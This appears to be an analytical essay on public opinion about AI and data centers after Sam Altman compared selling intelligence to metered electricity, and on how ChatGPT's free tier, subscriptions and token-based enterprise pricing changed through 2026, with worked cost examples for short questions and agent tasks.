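The angry posts can't show how many people disliked the remark. The nearest evidence is polling about AI in general.

The best-timed poll is NBC News (2026), which surveyed 1,000 registered voters by phone or through a survey sent by text message. It asked how they felt about a list of people, groups and other names, including "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence", on a scale from very positive to very negative. On AI, 26% were positive, 27% neutral and 46% negative. In a separate question, 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34% said the opposite. The margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, far too small to reverse either result.

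The interviews ran from 27 February to 3 March, ending eight days before Altman spoke, so the respondents could not have been reacting to his meter remark.

Many people who used AI did not have a positive view of it. In the same poll, 56% said they had used a tool such as ChatGPT in the previous two or three months. Even if every voter with a positive view was a user, more than half of users were neutral or negative. Pew Research Center (2026) found a similar pattern among adults in general. About half use chatbots, and more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. This makes the hostility to a meter easier to understand, because people can resent a bill for something they use but never much liked, as many do with their power company.

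Younger voters were the most hostile in NBC's poll. NBC's report on the results, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, gives a net rating (the positive share minus the negative) of minus 44 among voters aged 18 to 34 and plus 2 among men over 50. Only about a quarter of the sample, some 250 people, was under 35, so the exact figure for that group is uncertain, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

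Whether young people dislike AI most depends on what a pollster asks. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports a late June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That was the first majority Pew had found in this age group, but the figure for people aged 65 and over was higher, at 59%.

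Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys because opinion online is unrepresentative and he didn't trust any single question. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though many people chose a middle answer when a survey offered one. For example, 37% told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited. Roser used only polls that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join can be badly wrong. One such open poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the question to a random sample, 3% did.

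Many voters shared the negative view of AI held by Altman's critics, but the critics were much less typical in how strongly they felt. NBC found that 22% of voters were "very negative" about AI, about the same share were "somewhat negative", and a third thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Between a quarter and a third of voters already viewed AI fairly favorably, although The Poke had announced in March that "nobody" was buying Altman's vision.

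### Whether the remark changed anyone's mind

Polls taken after 11 March don't establish whether the clip turned people against AI. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March, just over a week after the clip appeared, and 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a rise of 11 points since April 2025. The rise is large, but it could have happened at any time in those eleven months, during which people also heard a lot about layoffs, chatbots and power bills.

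Pew Research Center has asked the same question every year since 2021, which makes its results more useful here. The share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then hardly moved, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The two-point rise in 2026, the year of the meter remark, is about what chance alone could produce.

Concern among under-30s rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026, but it had also risen by eight points the previous year, before Altman's remark. Worry about jobs is a more likely reason than anything he said at the summit. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

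None of these polls included a question about Altman's remark. They measure views of AI, and a poll that finished before the speech or overlapped with it can't show that the speech changed anyone's mind. A pollster could test this by showing the clip to a random half of a sample and asking everyone the same questions afterward. Showing the full passage to a third group would reveal whether the scarcity argument makes selling intelligence on a meter more acceptable, as OpenAI's defenders might hope.

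Altman's remedy for expensive intelligence, building as much capacity as possible as soon as possible, also conflicts with public opinion. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it.

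### Data centers, in polls and on the ballot

Opposition is stronger when people are asked about a data center nearby. From 2 to 18 March, a period that includes the summit, Gallup asked Americans about building an AI data center in their area. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were against it. Of all respondents, 48% were strongly against it and 7% were strongly in favor. Nuclear power, the industry from which Altman took his slogan about cheap intelligence, met less opposition. A nuclear plant in their area was opposed by 53%, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

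The opposition extended beyond people who disliked AI. Age made little difference. Gallup found that 74% of adults under 35 and 69% of those aged 55 and over were opposed. In a follow-up survey in April, half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. About a fifth gave economic reasons, including higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself.

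In a survey that Fortune (2026) reported in June, only 23% of people thought there might be a data center near their home, including 8% who were sure. Most opponents were therefore judging by what they had heard or expected. They could still be right to object, since a large new customer's effect on the local grid is easier to prevent than to undo. But they had also heard about some benefits. Pew's January survey of 8,512 adults, which the research firm SSRS also published, found that more people thought data centers were good for local jobs (25%) than bad for them (15%), though 38% thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs and only 6% thought they were mostly good.

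On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). All but one went against the industry. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives and that 77% of voters took the side opposed to data centers.

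Mahoney also overstates the results in the other nine states, writing that voters there either banned data centers or halted all planned ones. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists more varied results. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Granville, Piqua and several other towns approved outright bans, while Defiance, Sunbury and others banned only data centers using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the questions in Illinois and one in New Jersey were advisory, so their results were not binding. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million, whether or not it is a data center.

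The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where 325 of 430 voters rejected a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Rogelberg (2026), in *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer*, presents this as a vote in favor of data centers. Voters did reject making data centers harder to build, but construction of Harwood's own had begun more than a year earlier, so they were not deciding whether to have one. Rogelberg uses another tracker's count of 45 measures. The counts probably differ because some measures, like Harwood's, cover more than data centers.

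About forty local contests can't stand in for a national poll, because campaigners put measures on the ballot where they already have support, so lopsided results are expected. Still, 77% is close to the 71% Gallup found nationally, and Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. But someone who voted for a ban may not object to buying AI by the token.

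The votes matter more for their effect on Altman's argument than as a measure of anger at it. He had warned that too little capacity would push prices up until only the rich could afford AI. Every town that bans data centers makes capacity a little harder to build, though developers can go elsewhere. If enough towns did so, residents protecting their water and power bills could help cause the high AI prices that the clip's critics feared. Those residents might reasonably reply that nobody had offered them a share of cheap AI in return for accepting data centers. Rogelberg reports that companies including OpenAI are responding by rebranding their projects and promising local benefits.

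### Would people rather pay by use?

None of the national polls above asked whether people would prefer a meter to a subscription, and most Americans have little experience of either. Only about 3% of households were paying for AI in February 2026, though the number had grown by about 10% in a year, according to Bank of America Institute figures (Michigan Public, 2026). The figures cover only the bank's own customers and leave out people whose employer or university pays. In October, *Most Americans use AI, but few are willing to pay for it* (Broderick, 2026) reported that most people still didn't want to pay for AI. The choice between a meter and a subscription hardly matters to them, because either would be a new bill for something they get free.

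Businesses have thought more about paying for AI by use. In a survey of software buyers by Futurum Group (2026), 42.9% preferred to pay for generative AI features this way, up 5.3 points from the second half of 2025, making it the most popular option. For their core business software, the share who wanted to pay by use had fallen to 30.1%, because they wanted predictable costs. A company that isn't sure how much its staff will use an AI feature has good reason to avoid a flat fee for everyone. That flexibility is less useful to a household if nobody there tracks token use.

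## What has happened to prices and access since March

Since Altman's talk, OpenAI has made the free tier of ChatGPT more generous, which goes against the accusation that the company was putting intelligence behind a paywall. It has also put more of its paying customers on something like a meter, which is close to what Altman predicted. Subscribers were already complaining about this on 1 December.

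### What people get without paying

In late April 2026, free users could send ten messages every five hours, according to Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026*. Engadget's guide *ChatGPT* reports that on 6 August OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, starting the following week. Separate limits on making images and uploading files stayed in place.

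Free users can also search the web, have the model analyze their data and ask it to think for longer, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) also lists limited use of deep research, which produces long reports from many sources, and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The clip didn't stop OpenAI's audience from growing. On 29 September, the company said that 1.2 billion people used its products every week. ChatGPT alone had a little over 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

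OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, a month before the summit. It shows them only on the free and Go plans, and never to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. By 11 August it had extended them to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reports that OpenAI chooses ads partly by the topic of the conversation and by earlier chats. When the test began, free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

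The other limit is quality. In August, free users got GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. OpenAI's rate card for large business customers prices Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra, a top model released in September, at $10 and $50. The fiftyfold difference in input price shows how far apart the two products are, though Astra is not fifty times as good. This bears out the suspicion of Gizmodo's writer in March that people would get what they paid for.

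Luna's low price also helps explain why OpenAI could afford to be generous to free users. Twenty 750-word exchanges a day cost about 84 cents a month at list price, which advertising could plausibly cover. So free users did not lose ordinary text chat to a shortage of compute, which might have happened if each conversation had been expensive.

### A meter inside the subscription

When Altman spoke, individual plans cost $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro, as listed in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. Plus had stayed at $20 for three years. OpenAI has since added a $100 version of Pro, on sale by late April, and a $500 version, on sale by the end of September. The $500 version includes a high-speed mode called Ultrafast.

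Some customers also got less for the same money. OpenAI reopened the $200 plan to new subscribers with a lower usage allowance, according to its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Existing subscribers could keep the old allowance until 29 October. OpenAI said the reduction reflected its "increasingly efficient models".

That explanation is reasonable up to a point, since a smaller allowance can cover the same work if a model needs fewer tokens to do it. But the subscriber then pays the same price for the same work, and OpenAI keeps the saving. In *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, Albergotti (2026) connected the new tiers to a shortage of compute and noted that always-on assistants would be costly for OpenAI to run. Both explanations may be true, since a company short of chips has a strong reason to limit usage by its heaviest users.

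In December, OpenAI made a bigger change by combining subscribers' allowance for ChatGPT conversations with their allowance for Codex and Work, its tool for office tasks. Until then, someone who ran out of Codex could still talk through a problem with ChatGPT's reasoning models. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* says that the single allowance applies to the Plus, Pro and Business plans and is measured in tokens. A subscriber who uses up the allowance can wait for it to reset, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits for some features.

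In effect, a Plus subscriber buys a bundle of tokens for $20 a month, much as people once bought mobile phone plans with a fixed number of minutes. OpenAI has kept the subscription and now meters usage within it, whereas IBTimes UK had expected metered billing to replace the subscription.

Households can look up the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity, but OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the combined allowances when *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) described the change on 25 November. Subscribers can see how much of their allowance is left, but this is less useful if they don't know the total.

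On 1 December, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported that Plus subscribers were using up their allowances in minutes. At the rate in the headline, a five-hour allowance would run out in 28 minutes. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux had called the previous way of counting usage a "billing mistake". The company's correction for GPT-6.2, its newest family of models, meant that people could reach their limits up to "40% faster", so an allowance might last only about 70% as long.

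OpenAI had expected that most users would not have to wait for a reset more often than before, and a few angry Reddit posts can't show whether it was wrong. But the complaint about transparency doesn't depend on how many users were affected. Subscribers asked how OpenAI calculates their usage, and anyone who pays by quantity is entitled to know that.

Ordinary conversation in Instant chat, the mode that answers without long reasoning, still does not use the shared allowance. The December change therefore mostly affects people who write software, analyze long documents or run agents.

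Many large businesses, however, do pay as Altman described. OpenAI's rate card for its token-based Enterprise agreements replaces a fixed rate per message with a charge for every token, including those used in Instant chat. A web search costs an extra cent, and voice costs five cents a minute on top of the tokens. Ultrafast multiplies the token rates by six. Some businesses are still on older agreements that use credits. Developers also still pay by the token.

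### Two bills

The Enterprise rate card gives this formula for a bill:

Cost = (new input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

For GPT-6 Sol, the model behind ordinary GPT-6 in ChatGPT, a million tokens cost $2 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. Cached input is text the model has recently processed and OpenAI has kept for reuse.

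A 750-word question with a 750-word answer, about 1,000 tokens each way, now costs 0.2 cents for the input and one cent for the output, or 1.2 cents in total. In March, the same exchange with GPT-5.4 cost 1.75 cents. If the model also produces 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens, the total is 6.2 cents, down from a little over nine.

An agent's bill is very different because an agent works in many steps, and at each step the model has to read the whole record so far. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in a large program. The agent starts with 50,000 tokens of code and instructions and takes 100 steps. At each step it writes 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 tokens of results back, so the record grows by 2,000. By the end, the model has written 100,000 tokens and read about 15 million, although only about 250,000 of the tokens it read were new.

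| | Short question | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 0 | 14,750,000 |
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost with GPT-6 Sol | 1.2 cents | $4.45 |
| Cost with GPT-6 Astra | 6 cents | $22.25 |

The token counts are illustrative, and real tasks vary enormously. With GPT-6 Sol, this task costs about 370 times as much as the short question. It would cost much more, about $31, without the discount for cached text, because OpenAI would charge the full input rate every time the model reread the record.

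A hypothetical employee's 200 short questions a month would have cost $3.50 in March and $2.40 by the autumn. If the employee had also started giving an agent one task every working day, twenty of those tasks would add $89. The monthly bill would then be more than $91, even though each token is cheaper.

The employer may be happy to pay that bill if each $4.45 task saves an hour of someone's time. Still, the bill explains how Altman can be right about falling prices while his customers complain about costs. At an OpenAI event in early June, he admitted that the cost of tokens had become a "huge issue", according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Morales adds in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman acknowledges rising AI token costs* that some clients had spent their entire 2026 AI budget in the first quarter, and that Altman said OpenAI's clients had not raised cost concerns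 before.

Altman also said that the heaviest user inside OpenAI went through about 100 billion tokens a month. At GPT-6 Sol's later rates, that many tokens would cost around $20,000 if almost all of them were cached input and around $200,000 if almost all of them were new input.

List prices have moved in both directions since March. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor that tracks them on its blog, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at twice the price of its previous flagship. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the price of the models they replaced. GPT-6.1 Terra, a later mid-sized model, costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $12 for GPT-5.6 Terra. So the price of a given level of ability has fallen, but customers who always want OpenAI's flagship have had to pay more.

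### The thousandfold claim

Altman's best evidence for abundance at the summit was his claim that getting the same answer to a hard problem cost about a thousand times less with GPT-5.4 than with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He said the models were 16 months apart, then added that he might be "a little bit wrong on the timeline".

List prices account for only a small part of that reduction. OpenAI launched o1 at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-5.4 costs a sixth as much for input and a quarter as much for output. For the bill to fall a thousandfold, GPT-5.4 would also have to reach the answer using about 1/250 as many output tokens. If o1 needed 100,000 tokens, costing $6, GPT-5.4 would have to use only 400, costing 0.6 cents.

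That could happen with a problem that GPT-5.4 solves easily but o1 solved only after a long search or many failed attempts, though such a problem is unlikely to be typical. Altman may also have meant OpenAI's cost of producing an answer, which can fall faster than the price and which outsiders can't see. He did not name the problem or any test, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

Altman has given a much lower figure for the general trend. The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes him telling The Times that the price for a given level of intelligence "falls by about 10x per year" once a model has reached it. At that rate, the price would fall about 22-fold in 16 months and take three years to fall a thousandfold. The two figures are compatible if the thousandfold drop was unusually large and tenfold a year is closer to the average, but the average is the better guide for a customer planning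 a budget.

Even a tenfold yearly drop is hard to see in list prices alone. In the six months from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Sol, the input price fell by a fifth and the output price by a third. Sol may solve problems that GPT-5.4 could not, or use fewer tokens on problems that both can solve. But someone who asks it the same short questions as before saves only as much as the list prices fell.

### What Altman and OpenAI have said since

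Altman does not appear to have replied directly to the people who attacked the clip. In September 2026, he repeated the comparison that had offended them, likening AI to electricity in front of ministers from the G20 countries.

Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, took Altman's comparison further. According to Fritz AI's April guide, he raised the possibility of phasing out unlimited plans, which he compared to "unlimited electricity", and expected pricing to "significantly evolve". Unlike the shared token allowance, unlimited free chat doesn't fit that thinking, but a provider can easily afford to offer something that costs a fraction of a cent.

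OpenAI has meanwhile begun to move away from charging by the token. In July, its chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that businesses would soon stop watching token costs closely and that outcome-based pricing, where a customer pays when the AI has done the job, would get more attention within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that the company had begun offering this to some major customers for work such as handling customer support requests.

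Altman discussed the subject in October with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, heads the last part of the interview "Token pricing is fake". The heading doesn't attribute the phrase to either man. According to a Chinese summary of the conversation, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), Altman said he strongly disliked billing by the token. OpenAI had planned to stop doing so with its next generation of models and charge one price per task, but customers objected strongly and OpenAI found token billing hard to drop.

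Altman's dislike of per-token pricing is easy to understand, because the number of tokens has little to do with how useful the result is. The seller earns more from a rambling answer than from a concise one. According to 虎嗅网, the customers knew this and still preferred to pay by the token, even if padding made it more expensive, because they did not want an opaque price.

The customers had good reason to defend token pricing, because it lets them count the tokens, compare rates and test whether a rival does the same job for less. A seller that charges per task can instead set the price according to what the job is worth to the buyer. If the $4.45 repair in the example above saves a company $500, OpenAI might ask for $100. The critics on X who found the meter sinister in March might share the customers' reason for defending it, since it limits what OpenAI can hide.

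A price per task would still be metered, since a customer who orders more tasks pays more. In October, Altman therefore objected to the unit, and he had not withdrawn the idea that people will pay for intelligence according to how much they use.

The interview also undercut Altman's March argument that the answer to unequal access is to flood the market. In the Chinese summary, he says that if one company can spend $10,000 on compute for a contest and its rival can spend $100,000, the result is obvious. He also said that how society should think about allocating compute is a big question, and that the gap is widening between how ordinary people use AI and how the most advanced users do.

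OpenAI's research shows how wide that gap can get. Altman said the company spent about $10 million of compute on one proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and several hundred million dollars on mathematics in total. He would bet that the same proof will cost a hundredth as much within a year. It would still cost $100,000, and people with $10 million to spend will presumably have moved on to harder problems by then.

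Altman came closest to answering the wider public anger when he criticized his own industry, though he did not mention the meter. He told Collison that AI companies had not done "a great job of explaining to people" why the technology's possible harms are worth it. He said people hear that AI may cure cancer and make things cheaper, and then hear that they will have no job and no control over their future.
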